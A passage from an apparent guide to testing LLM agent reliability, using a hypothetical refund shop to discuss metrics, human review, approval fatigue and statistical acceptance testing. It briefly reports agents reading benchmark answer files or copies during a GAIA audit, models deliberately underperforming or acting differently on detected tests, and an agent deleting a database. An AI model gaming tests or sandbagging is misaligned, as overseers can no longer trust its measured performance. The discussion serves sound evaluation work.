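*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses the same kinds of metrics but, instead of combining them, sets a minimum for each before the test runs begin. An agent therefore can't make up for careless payments with steady running costs. Separate minimums are safer for a company deciding whether to deploy one agent, while a single score is mainly useful for tracking progress across many models. Pan, Hong and Xie would also add two dimensions, recoverability (whether people can undo an agent's failures) and governability (whether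 they can keep control of it).

### Whether enough accuracy would settle it

The Princeton metrics add little for an agent that is always right, because it is also consistent and can truthfully claim full confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that the metrics will therefore become redundant as models improve by arguing that this holds only at perfect accuracy, which models remain far from on realistic tasks. Until then, they argue, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, like the steady and erratic refund agents.

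Across the 15 agents on their dashboard, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, so ranking agents by accuracy gives nearly the same order. Part of this correlation comes from how the metrics are calculated. For instance, if an agent always claims full confidence, its Brier score equals its success rate. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) also cites an earlier finding that more accurate models tend to be more consistent on repeated tasks. But the separate metrics still distinguish agents of similar accuracy. Of two agents that solve 79% and 80% of tasks, one breaks a rule on 6% of tasks and the other on 1%.

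Models are already close to perfect accuracy on some tasks. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the strongest systems fail fewer than 1% of the tasks in a coding benchmark once its faulty tasks have been repaired or removed. This accuracy may not carry over to other work, however. In *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a model that scored between 82% and 94% on nearly all versions of a corrected successor to τ-bench scored between 28% and 61% on harder tasks of the same kind. On 80 of the 100 tasks in the test by Vrdoljak and colleagues, no model earned full marks in all five runs.

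Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, a blog post about the February draft, that they would change their minds if LLM agents reached three to five nines of accuracy in high-stakes work without supervision, which would make reliability "a non-issue". They don't think agents are on track to get there. Like Karpathy, they expect each extra nine to be about as hard as the last. They concede that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they don't believe progress will be linear. METR's trend implies an extra nine every 12 to 20 months at a fixed task length, which is faster than they expect for short tasks.

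How much the refund shop gains from predicting mistakes depends on its accuracy target. At 99% accuracy it has 1,000 mistakes a month to find, so it matters a great deal whether they fall on recognisable cases. At 99.99% it has ten, which it has already decided to accept, so predicting them would help little. Predicting severe failures would still be useful at any accuracy.

### When consistency isn't wanted

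Another objection is that some of these properties are undesirable in some jobs. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score high on consistency but be useless. An agent that varies its approach may also get around an obstacle that would stop one with a fixed routine. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest that each company weight the metrics to suit its purpose or leave some out. A refund agent can read records in any order, but it should give two customers with the same cracked kettle the same answer.

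Consistency also doesn't guarantee correctness. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran agents repeatedly on the same questions and compared their sequences of actions. When an agent used at most two different sequences, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. With four or more, it was right only 41% to 65% of the time. Disagreement between runs is therefore a useful reason to send a case to a person. On the hard questions, though, the marking scheme counted 52 of 61 consistent cases as wrong. The paper regards about 70% of those as genuine cases of an agent committing to a wrong answer. A company that escalated only the cases where runs disagreed would miss these errors.

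### What the study can't settle

Two benchmarks cover little of what companies use agents for, and the researchers tried only one harness for each. An outside review on PREreview, a site that publishes reviews of draft papers, criticizes the use of a single harness because companies make agents reliable mainly through retries, fallbacks and human checkpoints. The review also calls for guidance on weighting the metrics and a test of whether they overlap. If consistent models also tend to be well calibrated, for example, the overall score counts the same quality twice.

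The study asks the agents how confident they are because customers of the leading models usually can't see the models' internal workings, but wording the question differently might produce different answers. The safety scores depend on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which may miss violations or report false ones. The study also leaves out deliberate attacks, which a shop that pays out money has to expect.

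Faulty tests can distort scores on every dimension of reliability. On the original τ-bench airline tasks, agents looked more overconfident than they were because the tests marked some of their correct answers wrong. During an audit of GAIA, Princeton found that agents could read the answers from a file in their working folder, and that many had gone straight to online copies of the benchmark. The final version blocks both, but a company that gives its test agents web access should check the logs for the same behaviour.

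Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their metrics would have given warning of failures such as the Replit deletion. This is plausible, since the agent might have deleted a practice database during a test for severe errors. But they made this argument after the failures had happened, and nobody has yet shown that agents with higher scores cause fewer incidents in real use.

The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The study ran 26 tasks five times each, and those 130 attempts are far too few to check targets like the refund shop's. It recommends that companies build tests from their own data, with stricter requirements as people supervise less. The shop could start by running its agent five times on each of a few hundred closed cases in its staging copy, using customers' original messages.

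## Testing the agent at each level of autonomy

While clerks approve the hypothetical shop's refunds, its error rate depends on both the agent and the clerks. A low error rate doesn't show that the agent can work alone, because the clerks may be catching some of its mistakes.

### What people add while an agent works

Users often give an agent information it lacks. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, 32% of users' interruptions of Claude Code supplied missing technical context or a correction. Of the stops Claude Code made on its own, 13% were to clarify a vague request and 12% were to get missing credentials or access. An unattended agent has to guess or give up in these situations.

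People also end runs that are going wrong. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. Human supervision improved the results, largely because supervisors often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected. But supervising also narrowed their attention. Eight supervisors described switching between the agent's written plan and its live screen, and they often missed the agent's actions.

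Finally, people catch errors in finished work. Rabanser and colleagues call these people a "reliability backstop" and recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. A programmer can discard a coding assistant's inconsistent suggestion, but in an unattended workflow the same output is the final action. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. They don't say how far the requirements should rise, but a company can work that out from its own error rates.

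### The replacement condition

Suppose the refund agent gets 1% of requests wrong, and clerks who review every request catch 70% of the errors. (Earlier calculations assumed for simplicity that clerks catch every error.) The residual error rate is 30% of 1%, or 0.3%, or 300 requests a month.

The shop can remove the clerks only if something else does their share of the work:

agent's error rate when alone × share of errors that automatic checks miss ≤ acceptable residual error rate

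The shop could match the present error rate of 0.3% by improving the agent until it errs on 0.3% of cases, or by adding checks that catch 70% of the agent's current errors. It could also combine the two, with an agent that errs on 0.6% of cases and checks that catch half of those errors.

Matching the clerks' error rate of 0.3% isn't enough, because that is 30 times the shop's target of 1 in 10,000. If the agent errs on 1% of cases, checks would have to catch 99% of its errors to meet the target. The condition also has to hold for each severity class. A new check on refund amounts can't make up for losing a clerk who noticed emails containing another customer's address.

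### How many errors reviewers catch

The 70% is probably too high. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the checks that participants could run. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%.

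Participants rarely realized what they had missed. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so this doesn't prove that haste caused the misses. But in separate interviews, people said they checked less when they were rushed or after the tool had done well for a while. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), another interview study, found that some of the 17 experienced developers interviewed treated passed tests as a guarantee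 of correct code.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Dissanayake's participants caught half of the hidden defects that came right after a task with a failed check. When one correct task came in between, they caught one of 11.

Better displays may not solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that browses the web. Their final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. This resembles automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over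 one's own judgment. The refund shop should therefore show clerks the photos and the order record before the agent's explanation.

These were small studies of programming and web searches, and clerks who handle refunds every day may do better. The shop can measure how often its own clerks catch errors by mixing decisions it knows are wrong into their normal work.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this figure is weak evidence of inattention by itself. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused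 it. Auto mode, which has a classifier check each action instead of asking the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of this drop may be because people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than they would in their own code. Anthropic, which sells the product, doesn't report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in the experiment. But a 13.6% catch rate is so low that ordinary users could do several times better and still miss most dangerous commands.

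In these results, human review added little to the automatic check. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and people caught six of them. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. Using both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. In the replacement condition, the shop has to find another way to catch the errors that only its clerks catch. If its checks already find most of what the clerks find, it loses little by removing the clerks.

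Evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Prompts can also fail because they don't tell the reviewer enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved everything in advance, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. An approval screen for refunds should show the effect, such as "$40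 to the card that paid for order A-10482", and not just the name of the tool.

Asking a person to approve every action could even make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points per review, to a minimum of 20%. When the software sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64%, 42% got through, even though some dangerous actions then skipped review. The result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it isn't evidence about real people. Anthropic's experiment supports the assumption that reviewers catch less over time, but not that they catch everything at first.

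### The same tasks under four arrangements

The shop can measure what its clerks contribute by running the same requests under four arrangements:

- **Approval of every step:** a clerk clears each of the agent's 12 tool calls.
- **Approval of risky steps:** a clerk clears only the decision to pay or refuse.
- **Review of results:** the agent settles the case, and a clerk reads it the next day.
- **No review:** clerks see only the cases that the agent or the harness hands over.

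*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests logging low-risk steps and checking them later, and using a preview or approval for high-impact ones. It lists messages to outsiders, payments and deletions as actions that need an explicit rule. The shop's second arrangement mistakenly leaves emails out of the steps it treats as risky.

All the runs take place in the staging copy, which the shop resets each time. No clerk sees the same case twice. Clerks work full shifts because fatigue may appear only after many approvals. The shop knows the right answer to every case. In the runs without a clerk, testers must not help the agent. If someone answers the agent's question or restarts a stuck run, the case counts as an escalation.

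*ReplayRCA* (2026) tests an AI supervisor that watches an agent and can replace one irreversible action per run. The test penalizes the supervisor for letting a mistake through and for stepping in on a run that would have succeeded. The shop can likewise check whether the clerk's intervention helped by replaying the run without it.

The table gives invented results per 10,000 requests. Each review takes a clerk four minutes, which costs the shop $2 at $30 an hour. Approving a single tool call takes half a minute.

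| Measure (all figures invented) | Approve every step | Approve risky steps | Review results | No review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor errors that take effect (target: 100) | 30 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Ordinary errors that take effect (target: 1) | 50 | 30 | 150 | 150 |
| Severe errors that take effect (target: almost 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Needless escalations | 150 | 150 | 250 | 250 |
| Missed escalations | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
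| Usual time to detection | Before the call runs | Before the payment | 1 day | 3 weeks |
| Ordinary errors later put right | 5 | 3 | 60 | 15 |
| Review minutes per request | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Approving every step takes the most time but lets through more ordinary errors than approving only the decisions. The agent makes 100 wrong decisions in both arrangements. Clerks catch 70 when they consider each case as a whole, but only 50 when they spread their attention over 12 small requests.

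Without a clerk to answer its questions, the agent makes 150 wrong decisions instead of 100. Most of the extra 50 come from the 40 additional cases that it should have handed over. If the shop had tested the agent only with clerks present, it would therefore have underestimated the error rate after replacing them. At an error rate of 1.5%, automatic checks have to catch 99.3% of errors to meet the target, compared with 99% at an error rate of 1%.

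Reviewing results reveals errors sooner but doesn't prevent them. Clerks find 105 of the 150 wrong decisions the next day and correct 60. The other 45 they find are mostly payments that customers have already received. If clerks read each case during the two-hour payment delay described earlier, they could cancel those payments too.

The severe error is an email that contains another customer's records. Only the clerks who approved every step saw emails before they went out, so one such error in 10,000 requests is enough to rule out the other three arrangements until the shop fixes the cause, for example by having code fill in the order details.

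Review time belongs in the table because tests often omit it. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) complain in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* that evaluations usually measure an agent's accuracy and ignore the burden on the people who work with it. Time also affects accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the quality of human oversight depends on reviewers' workload and the evidence they have. Even with no review, clerks here spend about 12 seconds per request on escalated cases.

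### Whether the agent asks at the right moment

When fewer people watch an agent, it matters more that the agent asks for help when it should. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests this with programming and database tasks that researchers have altered so that they lack a fact the agent needs, contain an ambiguous request or give contradictory information. The agent has a tool for asking a person, but no instructions on when to use it.

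With complete information, models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. They solved only 4% to 24% when they had to decide for themselves when to ask for help. The necessary help was available in both cases, so most of the difference comes from not asking for it or asking the wrong question. These results date from April 2026, and newer models may do better. The researchers also trained a fairly small model to ask at better moments, which suggests developers can improve this skill directly.

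An agent could avoid missed questions by asking about everything, but one that asks 50 questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. The benchmark therefore uses a score called Ask-F1, which combines precision (the share of questions that were needed) and recall (the share of gaps the agent asked about). It is the harmonic mean of the two:

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

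The refund shop can apply the same formula to escalations. Suppose 300 of its 10,000 test requests need a clerk. Without review, the agent hands over 240 of them, plus 250 that it could have settled. Its precision is 49%, its recall is 80%, and its score is 0.61. When clerks approve the decisions, the score is 0.77.

This score gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, but the 250 needless escalations cost the shop about $500 in reviews, while the 60 missed ones could cost $3,000 if each led to a wrong payout. The shop should look at the two counts separately and use the combined score only to compare versions of the agent.

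Records of ordinary use can't replace such a test. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that the model can detect its own uncertainty to some extent. But the company warns that Claude Code may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Checking whether it does requires tasks with known gaps.

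### Should people stay in the loop?

Pan and colleagues suggest that human review may "endure as a deliberate design principle" rather than just a temporary limit. In the companies they interviewed, agents mostly supported experts, who supplied knowledge that the teams couldn't write into an automatic test. Zou and colleagues argue more broadly that developers should build systems in which people and agents work together before pursuing full autonomy. One of their reasons is that the law doesn't hold an agent responsible for its mistakes, whereas a company can often name the person who supervised it.

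Critics reply that this arrangement fails at scale. An opinion piece in SC Media argues that agents will multiply much faster than the people available to approve their actions. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap Why Human Oversight Fails Agentic Workforce* adds that automation bias cancels out the benefit of review, and recommends that people audit the rules that govern agents instead of individual transactions. Witts (2026), in *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try*, quotes Francis deSousa, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, as saying that a person in the loop is "just too slow" for many defences against attacks by AI agents.

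Volume matters more than speed for refunds, because a customer can usually wait a few hours. Reviewing 100,000 requests a month at four minutes each takes about 6,700 hours, or the work of some 42 full-time clerks, and ten times as many requests would need 420. People already supervise agents less on harder work. In Anthropic's sample of its business customers' agents, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

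The accountability argument is weaker than it looks, because a clerk who approves hundreds of requests by reflex can take the blame for an error they had little chance of stopping.

But the evidence against having people approve every action doesn't apply to all human review. The same Claude Code users who approve 97% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Some of these rejections may reflect taste rather than mistakes in the plans, but users evidently read plans more carefully than commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even in auto mode.

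The critics would keep people to write policies and handle exceptions. The remaining disagreement is whether a person should also see ordinary cases, and the answer can vary by type of case within the same shop. If clerks catch almost no errors that the checks miss on lost parcels, having them approve those refunds mainly adds cost. If they still catch 70% of the errors on damage claims, the shop needs another way to catch those errors before it lets the agent settle those claims alone.

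## Showing that failures are as rare as claimed

Suppose the hypothetical shop has added checks until its managers believe the refund agent meets their target of fewer than one wrong payout in 10,000 requests. Testing the agent on 1,000 requests won't confirm this, even if it makes no mistakes. An agent that fails on 1 request in 1,000, ten times the target rate, would still have a 37% chance of handling all 1,000 correctly.

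### The rule of three

If an agent fails on a share p of requests, independently each time, the probability that it completes n requests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the n at which an agent that only just misses the target would have a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is about −p, so n is about 3/p, which is known as the rule of three. Conversely, after n runs without a failure, the tester can claim a failure rate below 3/n. Drug companies use the rule to put an upper limit on the risk of side effects that never appeared in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

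| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures | Time for a clean test at the invented shop's full volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 | 22 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 | 9 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 | 3 months |

A single failure raises the number of runs required by more than half, because the tester now has to make it unlikely that a bad agent would fail at most once. The tester should also fix the length of the test in advance. If the shop plans for 30,000 runs but extends the test to 47,000 whenever it sees one failure, an agent that just misses the target has about a 7.6% chance of passing rather than 5%.

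When developers fix the cause of a failure, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start counting again from zero, as they usually want to do. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites an older result for this. This caution is sensible for an agent, since a new sentence in its prompt can change its behaviour on requests unrelated to the failure.

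The clean test often rejects good agents. An agent that fails on 1 request in 20,000, half as often as the target allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 requests without a failure. An agent would need a failure rate of about 1 in 285,000 to have a 90% chance of passing. A test of 105,000 requests that allows up to five failures is just as likely to reject an agent that fails on 1 in 10,000, but the agent that fails on 1 in 20,000 would pass it 57% of the time. The shop has to weigh a month of testing against the risk of rejecting an agent it could have used.

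Short tests can still be useful for common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines how well a 520-prompt test distinguishes a model with a given failure rate from one that fails half as often. If the worse model fails about once in 100 prompts, a test with no failures is strong evidence for the better model. If it fails once in 1,000, it is 77% as likely as the better model to complete the test without failing. Someone who thought the two equally likely before such a result should still give the worse one a 44% chance afterwards.

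### Nine days or thirty years

Testing the refund agent against its ordinary target takes nine days of traffic, which is manageable. Checking whether each of the 30,000 decisions was right is a greater burden, since it costs $60,000 if clerks review them all at $2 each.

The target for severe events, such as a fault that refunds thousands of orders, is one in ten years, or 1 in 12 million requests. By the rule of three, showing that the shop meets this target would take 36 million requests without a severe event, or 30 years of traffic.

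Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. If the system just meets that requirement, one copy will run for about 1.1 million years on average before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces the average wait for the first failure to about 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

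Removing bugs and extrapolating the trend in the failure rate doesn't save enough time either. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as developers removed the first few bugs. Butler and Finelli calculated that if the trend continued, the program would be good enough once 23 bugs were removed, but that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. Voting between several versions doesn't help, because a tester would still have to show that shared failures are as rare as claimed.

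They found an exception for systems that people use rarely but can test quickly. A system that receives one input a month, and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing. LLM agents partly fit this exception because a company can run thousands of copies at once. If each test request cost the shop 10 cents, 36 million would cost $3.6 million. But the shop would also need 36 million realistic requests, three times as many as it will receive in ten years. It would have to generate most of them with software, which would probably leave out situations nobody had thought of.

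### What else can count as evidence

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from a different calculation. If a system has run for some time without failing, and the tester knows nothing else about it, it has an even chance of failing within the same length of time again. By this reasoning, a refund agent that has handled 30,000 requests over nine days without a mistake has a 50% chance of making one in the next nine days. To be confident that it will run without failure for much longer, the tester needs strong reasons for confidence before the test begins.

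Littlewood and Strigini examined several possible reasons and found each of them too weak for extreme targets:

- **A good record with the same methods.** If ten earlier projects all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 11 in 12, or 92%.
- **Small changes to a proven system.** This is good practice, but a small change to software can introduce a large fault.
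- **Mathematical proof.** A proof covers a formal description of the system, and the real system may differ from it. In 1993 they could name no problem for which a proof gave practically complete assurance. The verified libraries described earlier suggest that this has begun to change for ordinary code, but nobody has a comparable proof for a language model's judgment of a photo.

Combining these with a long test justifies more confidence than any one of them alone, but not dramatically more. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

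Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that no single piece of software has to be that reliable. Under British nuclear industry guidelines at the time, engineers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety systems had to provide the rest of the protection.

The refund shop could divide its severe target in the same way. Suppose the severe event is an email containing another customer's records, and a separate scanner checks every outgoing email. If the agent drafts 30,000 emails without a leak, the shop can claim that the agent leaks records in fewer than 1 request in 10,000. If the scanner then catches all of 3,000 planted leaks, the shop can claim that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10 million, which is close to the target of 1 in 12 million and takes 33,000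 tests instead of 36 million.

The multiplication is valid only if the scanner is no worse at catching the agent's real leaks than at catching planted ones. If most of the agent's leaks were in attached images and the scanner read only text, the scanner would miss most of them. The shop can choose a scanner that works very differently from the agent, but the test of 33,000 can't confirm that their failures are unrelated.

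### Testing where failures cluster

Random testing is slow because almost every run succeeds. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer runs when a model's failures are concentrated on particular inputs.

They used nine templates for school arithmetic problems and varied the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. One template asks how many blue golf balls a juggler has, given the total number of balls, the fraction that are golf balls, and the fraction of the golf balls that are blue. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, running with little reasoning, almost always solved it, but 82% of its failures came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. With 168 balls, half of them golf balls, it answered 12 instead of 24. The other two models had similar weaknesses, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly getting 35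 × 43 wrong.

The researchers asked each question several times and took the majority answer, which removed most random slips and left the mistakes that a model makes repeatedly. They then used the cross-entropy method, a technique from the 1990s for estimating the probability of rare events:

1. The software draws a batch of questions with every name and number equally likely, and records the failures.
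2. It raises the probability of drawing the values that appeared in those failures, such as 2/7. Each adjustment goes only a tenth of the way, so that one unusual batch has little influence.
3. It repeats this for ten rounds, and the batches contain more and more failures.
4. It mixes some uniform sampling back in, so that every question can still come up.
5. It corrects for having chosen difficult questions. Each failure counts in proportion to the question's original probability divided by its new one. This ratio is the importance weight.

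To illustrate the correction with invented numbers, suppose glassware makes up 2% of refund requests, and the agent fails on 1 in 250 of those but only 1 in 50,000 of the others. Its overall failure rate is then about 1 in 10,000, and glassware accounts for 80% of the failures. A random test of 10,000 requests would find about one failure. If the shop instead makes half of the 10,000 test requests glassware, it will find about 20 glassware failures. Glassware is 25 times as common in this test as in real traffic, so each glassware failure counts as 1/25 of a failure. Together they count as 0.8 failures per 10,000 requests, which matches glassware's contribution in real traffic.

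The remaining fifth of the failures limits the gain. The test includes only 5,000 of the other requests and will probably find no failures among them, so the shop learns little about how often they fail. Overall, the test is about as precise as a random test of 24,000 requests, which is 2.4 times as large.

The actual reduction in questions varied just as much. For the template with the 2/7 problem, the method needed 2.4 to 5.4 times fewer questions than random testing. The largest reduction was 156 times, for Gemini on a template where failures were extremely concentrated. For every other combination of model and template, the reduction was at most about 17 times, and for a few there was none. These figures count each question once, however many answers went into the vote.

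Kim and colleagues tested small models on arithmetic, where software can compute the right answer and every input is a list of values. A refund request isn't a list of values, though the shop could use fields from its records, such as the type of item or the number of parcels. The method also can't be used to locate failures until some have been observed. The rarest failures the researchers measured precisely occurred at a rate of about 1 in 10,000, which is four nines rather than five. When a model answered a million questions without failing, they could report only an upper limit on its failure rate, of about 1 in 190,000.

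The comparison of models is still useful. On one template, all three were more than 99.9% accurate, yet one failed 2.4 times as often as the best, a difference that an ordinary benchmark would not have shown. A company could also fix a weakness like the one with 2/7, for example by having the model use a calculator.

A test full of difficult cases can't give a failure rate unless each case is weighted by how often it occurs in use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults to fix, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often users will meet a failure. Counting faults is a poor substitute for estimating how often they cause failures. In a classic study of nine IBM products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents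 one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

### What can invalidate the count

The rule of three assumes that each run is a fresh, fair trial, and a test can break that assumption in several ways.

**The runs may depend on one another.** Suppose the shop takes 300 old cases and runs each 100 times without a failure. It has 30,000 clean runs but only 300 different cases. If the agent always fails on certain kinds of case, the test shows only that such cases make up less than 1% of requests, not that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, recommends repeating the same prompts many times, because models that look alike after one to three attempts can have quite different failure rates, but warns that if the repeated answers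 are correlated, the calculated margins of error will be too narrow. The shop needs many different cases for its acceptance test and can use repetition to study how the agent fails.

Failures may also come in streaks, for example while a courier's records are out of date. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that a clean record sometimes justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. Scattered failures suggest that the system doesn't fail in streaks, but if the record is clean, a bad streak may not have started yet.

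**The test cases may be unrepresentative.** If the shop tests in March, it will miss the gift returns that arrive in January. Small differences in form can matter too. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only the prompt format moved an older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Deliberate fraud is even harder to represent, and the shop can learn little about how the agent handles it from a failure rate measured on honest customers' requests.

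**The graders may miss errors.** If clerks catch 70% of wrong payouts, the shop sees failures at 0.7 times their true rate and needs 3/(0.7 × p) clean runs, so 30,000 becomes about 43,000. If they catch 39%, as the programmers in Dissanayake's experiment did, it needs about 77,000. This correction works only if the clerks' misses are random. If a skilfully edited photo fools every clerk, a longer test won't reveal such errors.

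Graders can also reject correct decisions. If they do so once in 1,000 cases, they will report about 30 failures in a test of 30,000 cases even if the agent made no mistakes. The shop should therefore have a second person examine every reported failure and a sample of the approved cases.

**The agent may change.** If the shop changed the model, prompt, tools or harness every month and needed nine days of traffic to test each version, the agent would run without a valid result almost a third of the time. A company that wants to prove that its agent rarely fails has to change the agent less often or find a way to reuse some earlier evidence.

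**The agent may behave differently when tested.** Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. A model could also be more careful in a test than in real use. If it recognises the test and behaves differently throughout, all 30,000 runs are evidence only about how it behaves in tests, and more runs won't help. Real requests in their normal setting are a better test, which is one reason to try an agent in shadow mode or on a small share of live traffic.

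### Combining a test with earlier evidence

The rule of three does not use what the shop knew before the test. Bayesian methods start with that knowledge, expressed as a prior (how likely each possible failure rate is), and revise it as results come in. They give the probability that the agent meets its target, which is what managers usually want to know.

Suppose the shop replaces its model with a closely related one after 30,000 clean requests. It might decide that a third of the old evidence still applies and count it as 10,000 clean runs. In the simplest version of the calculation, the shop then needs 20,000 more clean runs instead of 30,000 to be 95% sure that the new model meets the target. The calculation is sound, but the one-third figure is a guess. If the new model has a weakness that the old one lacked, the shop could miss it because the 10,000 borrowed runs never tested the new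 model.

Salako and Muhammad avoid part of this problem with conservative Bayesian inference. The tester states only how likely the failure rate is to lie in each of a few broad ranges, and the method uses the most pessimistic prior that fits. The table shows how many runs, including failures, a tester needs before claiming a 99% probability that the next 46 will all succeed. The last column gives ranges because its values depend on where the tester divides the possible failure rates.

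| Failures in the test | Uniform prior (every failure rate equally likely) | Most pessimistic prior that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 39,294 to 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 to 62,567 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 to 86,230 |

The cautious approach requires a failure-free test about ten times as long. With some other choices of ranges, no number of successes after a single failure can establish the claim. This seemingly extreme outcome shows how much of the confidence in a shorter test can come from the shape of the prior rather than from the test results.

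Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply a related idea to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They calculate the result for a set of plausible priors and report the range. They also use results on one kind of task to help estimate reliability on similar tasks, such as programming in two languages. They assume that every task starts in a new session with no memory, so they exclude agents whose tasks affect one another. The refund agent starts each request afresh, but it reads records that its earlier refunds have changed, so the method fits it only approximately.

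### Reliable for whom

Two companies can use the same agent and get very different failure rates. Zhao argues that reliability is therefore a property of a model and its users together, and that a benchmark score can't substitute for it. In one evaluation Zhao cites, GPT-4o correctly answered 90.9% of the questions in one reading test and 55.2% in another. Its overall reliability depended heavily on how often users were assumed to ask each kind of question.

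Suppose the invented refund agent fails on 1 in 20,000 requests about kitchen goods but on 1 in 1,000 about clothes, because photos rarely show whether someone has worn a shirt. At a shop where clothes make up 5% of requests, it fails on slightly fewer than 1 in 10,000 overall and just meets the target. If a sale raises that share to 20%, wrong decisions rise from about 10 to 24 a month, although the agent has not changed. At another shop, where half the requests are about clothes, the same agent would fail on about 1 in 1,900.

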